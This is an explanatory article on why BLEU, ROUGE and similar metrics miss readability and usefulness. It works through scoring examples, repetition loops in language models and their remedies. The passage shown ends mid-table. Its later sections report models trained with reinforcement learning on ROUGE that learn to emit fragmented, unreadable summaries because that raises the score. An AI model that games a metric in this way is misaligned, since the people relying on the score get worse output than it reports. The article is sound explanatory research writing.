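# Why automatic similarity metrics miss readability and usefulness in generated text, and how human judgement is used to check them

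## What do BLEU and similar metrics measure?

Natural language generation is the branch of computing that deals with programs that write text, such as translations, summaries, reports from data and answers to questions. Since the early 2000s, many people who build these programs have relied on automatic similarity metrics to judge the writing. These formulas grade a machine's text by the words and phrases it shares with a reference, which is a text that a person wrote for the same purpose. The two best-known metrics are BLEU, which Kishore Papineni and colleagues at IBM published in 2002 for machine translation, and ROUGE, which Lin (2004) presented for machine-written summaries. Reiter (2026) recalls in *NLG Evaluation* that by 2010 the field expected a translation paper to report BLEU and a summarisation paper to report ROUGE. In 1990, none of the 25 papers at the main conference on language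 generation had contained a structured quantitative test.

Researchers use these metrics largely because human evaluation is expensive. Banerjee and Lavie (2005) point out in *METEOR* that judging translations by hand requires trained bilingual evaluators. Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn (2006) add in *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* that some jobs, such as checking every small change to a system during development, are hardly feasible by hand. A formula gives the same score every time, almost immediately.

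Speech recognition already had a metric of this kind, the word error rate, which counts the edits needed to turn the machine's transcript into the correct one. That works because a recording has roughly one correct transcript, whereas a sentence has many good translations, with different words and phrase order. Papineni and colleagues allowed for different words by using several reference translations at once, and for different phrase order by matching short runs of words wherever they appear in the sentence.

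### How BLEU works

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words. The phrase "to the American plane" contains four single words (unigrams), three bigrams, two trigrams and one 4-gram. BLEU starts from n-gram precision, the share of the machine's n-grams that also occur in a reference.

Plain unigram precision can give a perfect score to useless output. In a well-known example from the 2002 paper, the references are "The cat is on the mat" and "There is a cat on the mat", and a faulty system prints the word "the" seven times. Every word of the output occurs in a reference, so its precision is 7/7. Papineni and colleagues therefore clipped the counts, so that an n-gram counts at most as many times as it occurs in the reference where it appears most often. "The" occurs twice in the first reference and once in the second, so only two of the seven words count and precision falls to 2/7.

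Precision has another weakness, which clipping does not touch. A system that printed only "to the American plane" and stopped would score perfectly whenever a reference contained those words. The natural remedy would be recall, the share of the reference's n-grams that turn up in the output. But with four references recall is hard to define, since no sensible translation would contain all four wordings at once. BLEU has a brevity penalty instead. Let c be the total length of the machine's output and r the total length of the references, taking for each sentence the reference closest in length to the output. Then

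BP = 1 if c > r, and BP = e^(1 − r/c) if c ≤ r.

An output 10% shorter than its references loses about a tenth of its score. The full formula multiplies this penalty by a weighted geometric mean of the clipped precisions p₁, p₂ and so on. In nearly all published work the n-grams run up to four words and the four weights are equal, which gives

BLEU = BP × exp(¼ ln p₁ + ¼ ln p₂ + ¼ ln p₃ + ¼ ln p₄).

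BLEU multiplies the four n-gram precisions together, takes the fourth root and applies the brevity penalty. The result lies between 0 and 1, though researchers usually multiply it by 100. This geometric mean is zero if any precision is zero, and a decent sentence may share no 4-gram with its references. The standard calculation therefore adds up matches over the whole test set before dividing, and a score for a single sentence often needs smoothing, a small adjustment to the zero counts.

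### A score worked by hand

Callison-Burch and colleagues took an example sentence from a 2005 evaluation of translation systems run by NIST, the American standards institute. The first of its four reference translations reads "Orejuela appeared calm as he was led to the American plane which will take ..." The machine wrote "Appeared calm when he was taken to the American plane ..." This is 18 words long, counting punctuation marks as words.

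| N-gram length | N-grams in the output | Matched | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 15 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 17 | 10 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 16 | 5 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 15 | 3 | 0.20 |

Three of the 18 words do not count as matches. "When" and "taken" occur in none of the references, and clipping excludes the second comma because no reference has more than one. The closest reference in length also has 18 words, so r equals c and the brevity penalty is e⁰, which is 1. The product of the four precisions is 0.0306, and its fourth root is 0.418, so the sentence scores about 0.42.

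Seven bigrams fail to match, four of them because of "when" and "taken", which are reasonable English for what happened. The extra comma accounts for two more. The real mistake, the missing verb after "will", accounts for only one. The missing name at the start doesn't lower the score, because precision counts only words in the output. The output also avoids a brevity penalty because it is as long as the shortest reference.

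The score for the same translation also depends heavily on which references the evaluator has. Against the first reference alone, the machine's sentence keeps all its matches, but that reference is longer, at 20 words, so the brevity penalty lowers the score to 0.37. The fourth reference uses different wording, such as "quite calm" and "Miami in Florida". Against that one alone, the matches fall to 11, 6, 2 and 1, and the score is 0.16.

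The number of references also affects scores across whole test sets. In *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, Post (2018) scored one English-to-Finnish system at 22.04 with one reference and 25.25 with two, on the 0–100 scale. Tokenization, the rule for splitting text into words and punctuation marks, matters too. Common choices moved a single system's score by about one point on average and by as much as 1.8, which Post notes is more than many reported gains. Post therefore released SacreBLEU, a program that fetches the references itself and always splits them in the same way. Scores from before SacreBLEU, or from papers that do not state their settings, are hard to compare.

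### ROUGE and METEOR

ROUGE (Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation) reverses the comparison and measures how much of the reference the output covers, which is a natural measure for summaries. The tutorial *What is ROUGE and how it works for evaluation of summarization tasks* uses the output "the cat was found under the bed" and the reference "the cat was under the bed". ROUGE-1 counts single words. All six words of the reference appear in the output, so recall is 6/6, while precision is 6/7 because "found" is extra. Papers often report F1, which is twice the product of precision and recall divided by their sum, and here is 0.92. ROUGE-2 does the same with bigrams. Four of the reference's five bigrams appear among the output's six, so recall is 0.80 and precision is 0.67. The one extra word, though harmless, lowers the ROUGE-2 F1 to 0.73, from the 1.0 that an exact match would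 score.

ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence, the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. In the cat example this is the whole reference, so ROUGE-L equals ROUGE-1. The two scores differ when word order changes. Lin compares the reference "police killed the gunman" with two outputs, "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police". Both outputs share the same three words and the same bigram with the reference, so ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 cannot separate them. ROUGE-L recall is 3/4 for the first and 2/4 for the second. This ranks them correctly, though 2/4 is generous for an output that reverses who killed whom.

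Banerjee and Lavie designed METEOR to fix weaknesses in BLEU. It matches individual words in the output and the reference, first by exact form, then by stem ("computers" with "computer"), then by synonym. It combines precision and recall, giving recall nine times the weight, and then reduces the score by up to half when the matched words are scattered in many separate pieces. Banerjee and Lavie wrote that every metric up to then fell short of most of what a good metric should do.

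### What Papineni and colleagues claimed

The U in BLEU stands for "understudy". Papineni and colleagues offered the metric as a stand-in for skilled human judges when developers needed quick or frequent checks. They argued that it was cheap, worked for any language and agreed closely with human opinion. As evidence of this agreement, they reported that BLEU ranked five Chinese-to-English systems much as human judges did and distinguished human translations from machine ones.

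This was decent evidence for a modest claim. The test covered only five systems, and telling human translations from machine ones was not hard in 2002. The result cannot show that readers would notice a gain of one BLEU point, or that the score for a single sentence means much, and it has no bearing on texts other than translations. Callison-Burch and colleagues criticised BLEU but still thought it suitable for following broad changes in one system or comparing systems built on similar lines, though not for comparing systems that work in radically different ways. Reiter, in *A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU* (2018), similarly found that the later evidence supported only one use of BLEU, which was developers' checks on translation systems.

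### Readability, adequacy and usefulness

Readability, or fluency, is how well written and easy to understand a text is, judged on its own. Adequacy is how much of the intended content it conveys correctly. Usefulness is how far it helps its reader do what they need to do. Reiter (2019), in *Accuracy, Fluency, and Utility*, draws much the same distinction. For example, a program that writes match reports from game statistics could take an old report of a similar game and change the names and perhaps the score. The report would read well but be false. If the program instead printed ten true statistics in stock sentences, it would not tell a reader why the home side lost. A useful report would have to pick out, from perhaps thousands of figures, the few that explain the result. It would also need to be true and readable, so the three qualities are not independent, but a text can have one without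 the others.

BLEU is calculated from match counts and two lengths, with no term for fluency, preservation of meaning or usefulness in a task. Belz, Mille and Thomson (2025), in *Standard Quality Criteria Derived from Current NLP Evaluations for Guiding Evaluation Design*, sort evaluation methods by the information each requires. A person rating fluency needs only the output, while someone checking whether a paraphrase keeps its meaning also needs the input. Measuring how quickly people complete a task with a system requires people and a task. BLEU uses the output and the reference texts, so a higher score means only that the output is more similar to those particular texts.

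The Orejuela references illustrate the point about adequacy. The first reference scores a perfect 1. Changing "as" to "when" and "led" to "taken" preserves its meaning but lowers the score to 0.73. Changing only "calm" to "nervous" reverses the sentence's main point, yet it still scores 0.87. Each changed word breaks the n-grams that contain it, so the two harmless changes lower the score more than the serious one does.

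These metrics capture readability slightly better than usefulness, because a garbled sentence seldom shares long runs of words with a well-written one. Banerjee and Lavie describe BLEU's longer n-grams as an "indirect measure" of whether a sentence is grammatical, and Lin says that ROUGE with longer n-grams estimates the fluency of summaries. Both estimates depend on the reference text, so a fluent sentence in different words gets no credit for its fluency. The metrics don't measure usefulness even indirectly. "Miami" carries the same weight as "the", whatever the reader wanted to know, and in 2019 Reiter knew of no automatic metric that measured usefulness reliably.

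If a reference is readable, correct and useful, a very similar text probably is too, so similarity can serve as a proxy for these qualities even though the metrics don't measure them directly. This was a fair assumption for the machine translations of 2002. Most were clearly worse than a professional's, so making them more like the professional version usually improved them. The assumption becomes less reliable as machines improve. In the 2026 history, Reiter observes that large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, nearly always write fluently and sometimes write better than people do. When the output may be better than the reference, a low similarity score could mean that the text is either worse or better.

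## How can scrambled or repetitive text still score well?

BLEU counts the words and short phrases that a text shares with its references, but it doesn't measure where those phrases appear in the sentence or whether the words between them make sense. A text can therefore score well and still be unreadable.

### Rearranging a sentence

Callison-Burch and colleagues worked out how many arrangements of a sentence keep the same BLEU score. A sentence of k words has k − 1 bigrams. If b of them match a reference, the other k − 1 − b do not, and an editor could cut the sentence at each of these without breaking a match. Cuts at all of them leave k − b blocks. Since the blocks can go in any order, there are at least

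(k − b)! = (k − b) × (k − b − 1) × … × 1

arrangements that score no worse than the original.

The machine's sentence about Orejuela's flight has 18 words, counting punctuation marks, and 10 matching bigrams. Cutting it wherever a bigram doesn't match gives eight blocks: "appeared calm", "when", "he was", "taken", "to the American plane", the first comma, "which will" and "to Miami, Florida." These can be arranged in 8!, or 40,320, orders. One of them reads "Taken to Miami, Florida. which will when to the American plane, he was appeared calm", and it scores 0.42, the same as the original. Word order affects BLEU only through n-grams of two or more words. Every matched trigram or 4-gram consists of matched bigrams, so it lies inside one block and reordering the blocks doesn't break it. The length stays the same, so the brevity penalty does not change.

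The number is very large for long sentences with few matches. In the same 2005 evaluation, the system with the second-highest BLEU score produced some sentences with more than 10⁷³ such arrangements.

This argument concerns what the formula permits. Translation systems do not shuffle their output at random, and Callison-Burch and colleagues acknowledged that they had constructed the variants artificially. They also noted that the number of possible variants falls as a translation comes closer to a reference, so an 18-word sentence whose 17 bigrams all match has only one arrangement. But a good translation that is worded differently from the references may also have few matching bigrams, and BLEU then constrains its word order as little as a bad translation's.

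### Substituting words

BLEU does not constrain words that match nothing in the references. "When" and "taken" occur in none of the four Orejuela references, so any other unmatched words could replace them without lowering the score. Callison-Burch and colleagues suggest "black" and "helicopters". BLEU also cannot match synonyms, so "taken" gets no credit for being close in meaning to "led".

Using several references adds another problem, because a sentence can match phrases from different references. Callison-Burch and colleagues joined "was being led to the", "calm as he was", "would take", "carry him" and "seemed quite", then added the two unmatched words. The resulting sentence scored the same as the machine translation, even though it contains both "take" and "carry", which are alternative translations of one source word. Papineni and colleagues introduced multiple references to allow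 for legitimate variation, but each extra reference also adds phrases that a nonsensical sentence can match.

Every word also has equal weight, so changing "calm" to "nervous" lowered the Orejuela sentence's score only a little. A word's position affects the score more than its meaning does. An error near the start or end of a sentence lowers the score less than one in the middle, because fewer 4-grams contain a word there.

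### A case from a real evaluation

The 2005 evaluation also supplied a pair of real machine translations, rather than constructed examples. In one reference translation, Iran had announced that Kharazi would boycott a conference, after Jordan's King Abdullah II accused Iran of meddling in Iraq. Two judges rated each machine translation from 1 to 5 for adequacy and for fluency.

| | System ranked 2nd by BLEU | System ranked 6th by BLEU |
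|---|---|---|
| Matched words | 27 | 24 |
| Matched bigrams | 20 | 19 |
| Matched trigrams | 15 | 15 |
| Matched 4-grams | 10 | 12 |
| Adequacy | 3 and 2 | 5 and 4 |
| Fluency | 3 and 2 | 5 and 4 |

By these counts, both sentences score roughly 0.6 before any brevity penalty. The first contains the phrase "Kharazi's statements to the conference because of the Jordanian King", with no verb for the statements, so the reader never learns of a boycott. It also garbles the part about the king, who "stood accused Iran". The second conveys the whole message but uses "will not attend" instead of the reference's "would boycott", and "interfering" instead of "meddling".

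The system that BLEU ranked sixth came first in the human evaluation. English speakers had chosen among the machine's candidate phrases and edited the result. The editing made the text much easier to read but not much more similar to the references. One pair of sentences is not enough to tell how often this happens, but it shows that the problem also occurs outside artificial examples.

### Searching for the highest score

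Smith, Hardmeier and Tiedemann (2016), in *Climbing Mount BLEU*, searched for translations with very high BLEU scores. They took 52 German news documents that a standard statistical system had translated into English. A program proposed random changes, such as a different translation of a phrase or a swap of two phrases, and kept a change only if it raised the document's score. After about 33 million steps, the mean score rose from 19.3 to 50.4 on the 0–100 scale.

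Smith, Hardmeier and Tiedemann then compared the old and new versions of the first 100 sentences without knowing which was which. They judged the high-scoring version worse in 59 cases, better in 23 and equal in 18. Many of the declines were large, while most of the improvements were slight.

In one example, the reference is "in this sense, the measures will partially undermine the american democratic system", and the search produced "the democratic system in this sense, the measures partially undermine the american". It had assembled long matching fragments and put the remaining words where they lowered the score least. In another, the original translation ended with the good phrase "a number of other types of cancer". The search replaced the sentence with an exact copy of the less literal reference and left "cancers" after the full stop.

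The starting point made little difference. When the search began with random translations averaging 3.6, it reached 50.2 and produced similar nonsense. It could not go much higher because the system's phrases did not include the pieces of the real references. When Smith and colleagues substituted an artificial reference built from the system's own phrases, the search reached 98.4. So when a system cannot match the reference exactly, the highest-scoring texts may well be patchworks of phrases.

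A translation system in normal use has no access to the reference, so this experiment is a much harsher test than ordinary evaluation. Smith and colleagues said that BLEU often distinguishes good translations from bad ones when the translations weren't produced with BLEU in mind. Their result is a stronger argument against using the score as a target than against using it as an occasional check.

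### A paraphrase and a stutter

In an invented example, the reference is "the council approved the new bridge on monday". Text A is "on monday the council gave the bridge the go-ahead", and Text B is "the council approved the new bridge the new bridge". Most readers would prefer A, which is fluent and includes the day. B omits the day and repeats "the new bridge". Both texts have nine words if "go-ahead" counts as one, and the reference has eight.

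| | Text A | Text B |
|---|---|---|
| Matched words | 6 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Matched bigrams | 2 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Matched trigrams | 0 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
| Matched 4-grams | 0 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| ROUGE-1 F1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| BLEU, without smoothing | 0 | 0.59 |

A and B both have a ROUGE-1 precision of 6/9 and recall of 6/8, so their F1 is 12/17, or 0.71. A has no matching trigram, so its whole BLEU product is zero. One common smoothing method narrows the gap by adding one to the matches and totals for bigrams and longer n-grams, which gives A 0.25 and B 0.63.

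Clipping catches part of the repetition by not counting the third "the", the second "new" and the second "bridge", along with the repeated bigrams and trigram. Without clipping, B would score 0.75. B would also score higher if it stopped after the first "bridge", because its precision would then be perfect and the brevity penalty would leave it at 0.72. The repetition therefore lowers the score, but no more than any other three unmatched words would. "The council approved the new bridge despite local protests" has the same match counts as B, and therefore the same BLEU and ROUGE-1 scores, although its last three words tell the reader something new.

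Repetition can even raise BLEU when the output is too short. If the reference continued "on monday after a long debate", it would have 12 words, and the six words "the council approved the new bridge" would score only 0.37 because of the brevity penalty. Adding "the new bridge" again would raise the score to 0.42, since the smaller penalty outweighs the loss of precision. Repetition doesn't lower ROUGE recall, so B's recall stays at 6/8 however many times it repeats the phrase. It does lower precision and therefore F1, when a paper reports them.

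### Measuring repetition directly

A direct count of repeated phrases needs no reference. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, used the measure

seq-rep-n = 1 − (number of distinct n-grams ÷ number of n-grams).

Seq-rep-n is 0 when no n-gram occurs twice and approaches 1 as a text repeats itself more. Text A scores 0 for bigrams. Text B scores 0.25, because only six of its eight bigrams are distinct. B's six 4-grams are all different, so its seq-rep-4 is 0, but it would be 0.33 if the text repeated "the new bridge" once more. Long n-grams therefore miss a short phrase repeated once, while short ones pick up ordinary repetition. People repeat themselves a little, so the sensible target is the human rate, not zero. In the Wikipedia text that Welleck and colleagues used, human seq-rep-4 was 0.006.

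Other measures detect loops, in which a text repeats a phrase over and over. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) counted a text as looping if it ended with a phrase of two or more words repeated at least three times. *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026) instead finds the dominant n-gram in a text and measures how much of the text it covers. Holtzman and colleagues also reported Self-BLEU, which scores each text against all the others from the same system. A high Self-BLEU score is bad because it means the system writes much the same thing every time.

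Such counts measure only one defect. *GRUEN for Evaluating Linguistic Quality of Generated Text* (Zhu and Bhat, 2020) combines non-redundancy with grammaticality, focus, structure and coherence in a single score that also needs no reference text.

### Why language models repeat themselves

A language model is a program that uses the text so far to calculate a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Developers train it on large amounts of human writing, adjusting it to give high probability to the token that actually came next. Formally, training minimises the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) over all positions t.

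To produce text, the program also needs a decoding rule that uses these probabilities to choose tokens. Greedy search takes the most probable token every time. Beam search extends several partial texts at once and keeps those with the highest overall probability. In open-ended writing, both rules often produce repetitive loops, even though they seem reasonable because a good model should give good text a high probability.

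Holtzman and colleagues measured this with GPT-2 Large, a 2019 OpenAI language model. The model wrote 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens, each continuing the opening of a web page. In the table below, perplexity is low when the model gave a text's words high probability.

| Source of the text | Texts ending in a loop | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | 73.66% | 1.50 |
| Beam search, 16 partial texts | 28.94% | 1.48 |
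| Sampling from all tokens | 0.22% | 22.73 |
| Nucleus sampling, p = 0.95 | 0.36% | 13.13 |
| Human writers | 0.28% | 12.38 |

Beam search seems to do better than greedy search, but Holtzman and colleagues found that wider beams led to less repetition mainly because they produced shorter texts.

Loops persist because each repetition makes the next one more likely. Holtzman and colleagues repeated phrases in the model's context and found that a phrase's probability rose each time. This held for the vast majority of phrases they tried, even random ones. Greedy search keeps only one candidate text, so it cannot escape a loop once one has started. *Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production* (2025) adds that the effect is stronger for sentences with a higher initial probability.

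Human writing has about eight times the perplexity of text generated by greedy decoding, because people regularly use words that a model gives only moderate probability. Holtzman and colleagues conjecture that people do this because they avoid stating the obvious. If they are right, searching for the most probable text is a mistake in open-ended writing, however good the model is. They expect less trouble in translation and summarisation, where the input limits what the output can be.

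Welleck and colleagues blamed the training objective instead. Training improves the probabilities of all tokens, while greedy search uses only the most probable one. The model also learns to predict one token at a time from human text, so it gets no practice in continuing its own imperfect output. Their test model favoured repetition even when predicting the next word of human text. Its top choice had already occurred in the preceding 128 words 62% of the time, compared with 49% for the word the human writer had used.

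Researchers still disagree about why language models repeat themselves. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) divides the explanations into two families. One attributes the repetition to repetitive training text, and the other to copying circuits in the trained network, which continue patterns from earlier in the text. The two may be connected, since repetition in the training data affects whether those circuits form. Causal experiments have usually involved training a few models with one recipe, so it is hard to know how far their results apply to other models.

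### Three early remedies

Repetition was already a familiar problem in summarisation. See, Liu and Manning (2017), in *Get To The Point*, worked with news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. Their model used attention, a set of weights over the words of the article that determines which of them most influence the next word of the summary. They added a coverage vector, the running total of attention that each article word had received so far. For every step of training they then added a penalty:

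coverage loss = Σᵢ min(aᵢ, cᵢ),

where aᵢ is the current attention to word i and cᵢ is its total so far. If a word has already received 0.6 and now receives 0.5, it adds 0.5 to the penalty. A word that has received no attention before adds nothing, so the model learns to move on through the article.

The extra training took about two hours and cut duplicate n-grams to roughly the level of the human summaries. ROUGE-1 F1 rose from 36.44 to 39.53 and ROUGE-2 F1 from 15.66 to 17.28, because the summaries repeated less and so covered more of the reference. But copying the first three sentences of each article scored higher still, with a ROUGE-1 of 40.34. See and colleagues also noted that "smugglers profit from desperate migrants", a valid summary of one article, scores 0 because it shares no words with the reference.

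Nucleus sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues proposed, changes only the decoding rule. It keeps the most probable tokens until their total probability reaches a threshold p, then draws one of them at random in proportion to its probability. With p = 0.95, a model that gives its top three tokens 0.60, 0.25 and 0.12 would choose among those three. The randomness prevents most loops, and the cut-off removes thousands of unlikely tokens, one of which would eventually be drawn and make the text incoherent.

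A low repetition rate doesn't prove that text is readable. When a model sampled from all tokens with no cut-off, only 0.22% of its texts got stuck in loops, slightly less than the rate for human texts, but the writing was incoherent. One passage about stranded whales contained the invented word "umidauda". Holtzman and colleagues collected 20 human ratings for each of 200 texts per decoding method and combined them with the model's probabilities into a single score for quality and diversity. Nucleus sampling, which applies a cut-off, scored 0.97, while unrestricted sampling scored 0.67.

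Welleck and colleagues' remedy, unlikelihood training, changes the model itself by adding a second term to the usual loss, −α Σ log(1 − p(c)), which grows when the model gives high probability to unwanted tokens c. In the simpler version, the unwanted tokens are the earlier words of the passage, excluding the correct next word. In the stronger version, the model writes its own continuations, and the penalty applies to every token in a repeated n-gram.

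With greedy search, the ordinary model had a seq-rep-4 of 0.442. The simpler version reduced it to 0.283, and both versions together reduced it to 0.058. With beam search, it fell from 0.523 to 0.013, close to the 0.006 measured for human text. Perplexity on human text rose only from 25.64 to 26.72, so the model predicted ordinary text almost as well as before.

Paid raters preferred the new model's continuations to the ordinary model's in 82% of comparisons, but that baseline used beam search and was very repetitive, so it was easy to beat. When the ordinary model used nucleus sampling, the raters chose the new model 59% of the time, which was not a statistically significant lead. A smaller group of language researchers chose it 83% of the time. *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration* (2022) points out that the simpler version of the method can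 raise the probability of irrelevant tokens while lowering that of repeated ones.

### Repetition in current models

Repetition became less severe as models grew and their training data improved, but it returned with reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested nine open reasoning models on problems from an American school mathematics contest. They counted a response as looping if some run of 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times. With greedy search, a 1.5-billion-parameter model looped in 76% of its responses and a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family in 37%. Several ordinary chat models looped very little.

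Models repeat themselves partly because going back is easier to learn than going forward. Suppose a small model learns from the output of a larger one, and the larger model takes the correct next step 70% of the time and returns to an earlier point 30% of the time. If the small model cannot tell the correct step from four wrong ones, it spreads the 0.7 across all five and gives each 0.14. Going back still has 0.3, so greedy search, which always picks the most likely option, goes back every time. Pipis and colleagues confirmed the effect with small networks trained on an artificial path-finding task. Among real models, one small model looped in 51% of responses to the hardest problems and 13% of responses to the easiest.

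Many developers deal with this by raising the temperature, a setting that makes the choice of tokens more random. This removes most of the loops but not the underlying error. In the path-finding task, the network at temperature 1 still needed 67.4 steps on average, while a perfect learner would have needed 24.6.

Ordinary prose is now less prone to repetition loops than structured output such as tables, lists and data files. In *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, Chen and Wang (2026) ran two open models with their developers' recommended settings. Qwen3-4B looped in 0% of cases when asked for prose and 21% when asked for structured output. For Llama-3.1-8B, the rates were 7% and 16%.

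Chen and Wang also showed that nucleus sampling, proposed in 2019 as a cure for repetition, can trap a model in a loop. If the threshold is 0.9 and the model gives the loop's next token a probability of 0.93, that token passes the threshold alone and the sampler discards every alternative. When they repeated phrases up to 200 times in eleven open models, between 71% and 100% of the phrases became locked in this way, depending on the model. Without a cut-off, none did. In practice the difference is smaller, because a loop that continues with near certainty will usually last until the length limit anyway. At a low temperature with no cut-off, Qwen3-4B still looped to the limit in 53 of 360 structured outputs, compared with 59 under the recommended settings.

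Reported rates for other recent models vary widely, partly because definitions differ. *One Byte, One Token* (2026) found a repeated 8-gram in 46% of answers from its own experimental 27-billion-parameter model, against 13% for another open model and 6% for a commercial one on the same prompts. A repeated run of eight words need not be a loop, so these figures overstate how often readers would see one. For the leading closed models, the evidence is mostly anecdotal. In a 2026 bug report titled *"are" you chewing my tokens?*, a user of the programming tool Cursor described Claude Opus 4.6 filling about a thousand tokens of its reasoning with the word "are". The reply on the forum was that this was a known issue that had also affected other models.

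Software that runs language models can also penalise repetition while the model writes. The machine learning writer Sebastian Raschka describes the usual methods. A repetition penalty lowers the probability of tokens that have already appeared, a frequency penalty grows with the number of times a token has appeared, and a no-repeat rule forbids any token that would recreate an earlier n-gram. Raschka warns that strong settings can damage code, quotations and names, where repetition is legitimate.

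Chen and Wang measured this trade-off. They ran 1,800 structured requests on five models. With the recommended settings, 319 outputs looped until the length limit. DRY, a widely used penalty that grows with the length of the passage being copied, reduced this to 150. But DRY lowered accuracy on mathematics problems by 2.5 to 14.2 points, because derivations reuse the same expressions. Their own penalty grows with the number of times a continuation has already occurred. With it in place of DRY, 92 outputs still looped, but only one ran to the length limit, and accuracy in mathematics stayed at the level of the recommended settings.

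The new penalty still hurts performance when the user wants repetition. On a test of exact copying, the two models succeeded in 126 and 120 of 160 attempts with the recommended settings, but in only 76 and 62 with the penalty.

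## What happens when a model is trained to raise the score?

Penalising repetition corrects one known defect. From the mid-2010s, many researchers tried something more ambitious and trained models to raise BLEU or ROUGE directly.

### Why researchers trained on the metric

A summarisation model learns by predicting the next word of human-written summaries, but researchers judge it by the ROUGE score of the whole summary. Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, began with the usual next-word loss,

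L_ml = −Σ log p(y*ₜ | y*₁ … y*ₜ₋₁, x),

where x is the article and y* is the reference summary. They gave two reasons why a lower loss does not always bring a higher ROUGE score. One is exposure bias: the model has had no practice in continuing its own imperfect output, so its errors accumulate. The loss also treats one reference as the only right answer, although an article has many good summaries. ROUGE gives at least some credit for a different arrangement.

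Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016), in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, noted a related problem in translation. Next-word training shows the model only correct sentences, so the model cannot directly learn that a slightly wrong translation is better than a very wrong one.

Training directly on the score would address all of this, but the score has no usable gradient. A tiny change in the network's weights usually leaves the chosen words, and therefore the score, unchanged. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem by having the model generate whole texts, scoring them with the metric, and making the higher-scoring ones more probable.

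### The self-critical loss

Paulus and colleagues used self-critical training, in which the model's own best guess sets the standard. For each article, the model writes one summary, ŷ, by greedy search and another, yˢ, by sampling. A reward function r, here ROUGE-L, compares each summary with the reference. The loss is

L_rl = (r(ŷ) − r(yˢ)) × Σ log p(yˢₜ | yˢ₁ … yˢₜ₋₁, x).

The sum is the log-probability of the sampled summary, which is negative. If the sampled summary scores higher than the greedy one, the bracket is also negative, and the loss falls as the sampled summary becomes more probable. If it scores lower, training makes it less probable. If the scores are equal, nothing changes.

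Suppose the reference is again "the council approved the new bridge on monday", and greedy search produces the fluent paraphrase "on monday the council gave the bridge the go-ahead". The longest common subsequence is "the council the bridge", so the ROUGE-L F1 is 8/17, or 0.47. Suppose the sampled text is "the council. the new bridge on. monday the." Seven of its eight words appear in the same order as in the reference, so it scores 14/16, or 0.88. The bracket, which is the greedy score minus the sampled score, is −0.40, so training makes the fragments more probable.

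Most of the failures below happen because the reward has no term for readability, so training can make the text less readable whenever that raises the score. The model starts out writing readable text because it learned to predict human sentences, but nothing in the reward loss keeps the text readable.

Paulus and colleagues foresaw the problem and kept the next-word loss in a mixture:

L_mixed = γ L_rl + (1 − γ) L_ml.

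"A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization" combines a loss that rewards higher ROUGE scores with L_ml, a loss that trains the model to predict human-written summaries. L_ml is meant to keep the output natural. The ROUGE loss has a weight, γ, of 0.9984, which seems to leave almost no room for L_ml, but γ also compensates for the different sizes of the two losses.

### A higher score and a worse summary

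Paulus and colleagues trained three versions of one model on CNN and Daily Mail articles. Both reward-trained versions started from the best next-word model. For the human test, they drew 100 articles at random and showed raters each article with the summaries side by side, without revealing which was which. Five raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, scored each summary from 1 to 10 for readability and for relevance, meaning how well it captured the important parts of the article.

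| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-word loss only | 38.30 | 14.81 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward only | 41.16 | 15.75 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Mixed loss | 39.87 | 15.82 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

Training on the reward alone produced the highest ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores and the least readable summaries. Paulus and colleagues give no significance tests, but a 2.58-point fall in readability across 500 ratings is unlikely to be due to chance. The mixed model's 0.28-point lead over the next-word model is much less certain.

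One of the test articles is about Jenson Button, a racing driver who failed to start the Bahrain Grand Prix. The reward-only summary opens with two good sentences and then breaks into fragments: "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races. . The race. To lead 2,000 laps." It still had the highest ROUGE-1 score, 50.00, against 44.00 for the mixed model's summary and 41.58 for the next-word model's. Several of its fragments, such as "Lewis Hamilton has" and "ahead of", also occur in the reference, which raises its score. The mixed model's summary reads better, but it calls Button somebody's "team mate in the 11 races in Bahrain". The article does not say this, and neither loss measures factual accuracy.

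How the text gets worse depends on the metric. When Paulus and colleagues used ROUGE-2 as the reward, the summaries almost always ran to the maximum length and often stopped abruptly.

Scialom, Lamprier and colleagues (2019), in *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models*, found the same decline in a different model. Training with a ROUGE-L reward raised ROUGE-1 from 42.24 to 45.62 but lowered readability from 7.07 to 2.14 out of 10, as rated by three English speakers on summaries of 50 articles. The summaries tended to start sensibly and become meaningless as they grew longer. ROUGE-2 fell from 17.78 to 16.30, a sign of broken phrasing that ROUGE-1 alone did not show. All the reward training in this study used a mixed loss that kept some next-word training, so keeping it does not reliably protect readability.

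### A reward based on questions

Scialom and colleagues then tried a reward based on the information in a summary. A program blanks out a name in each of several sentences from the article, and a question-answering model fills in the missing names using only the summary. The reward depends on how well the model's answers match the right ones and how much probability it gives to the right answers. The reward needs no reference summary. It also depends a little on readability, because a question-answering model trained on ordinary language needs reasonably ordinary language to work on.

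They combined the two question-answering scores with ROUGE-L and fitted the weights to the ratings that Paulus and colleagues had collected. The resulting reward is

0.8576 × ROUGE-L + 2.274 × confidence + 0.6413 × answer overlap.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | Readability | Relevance |
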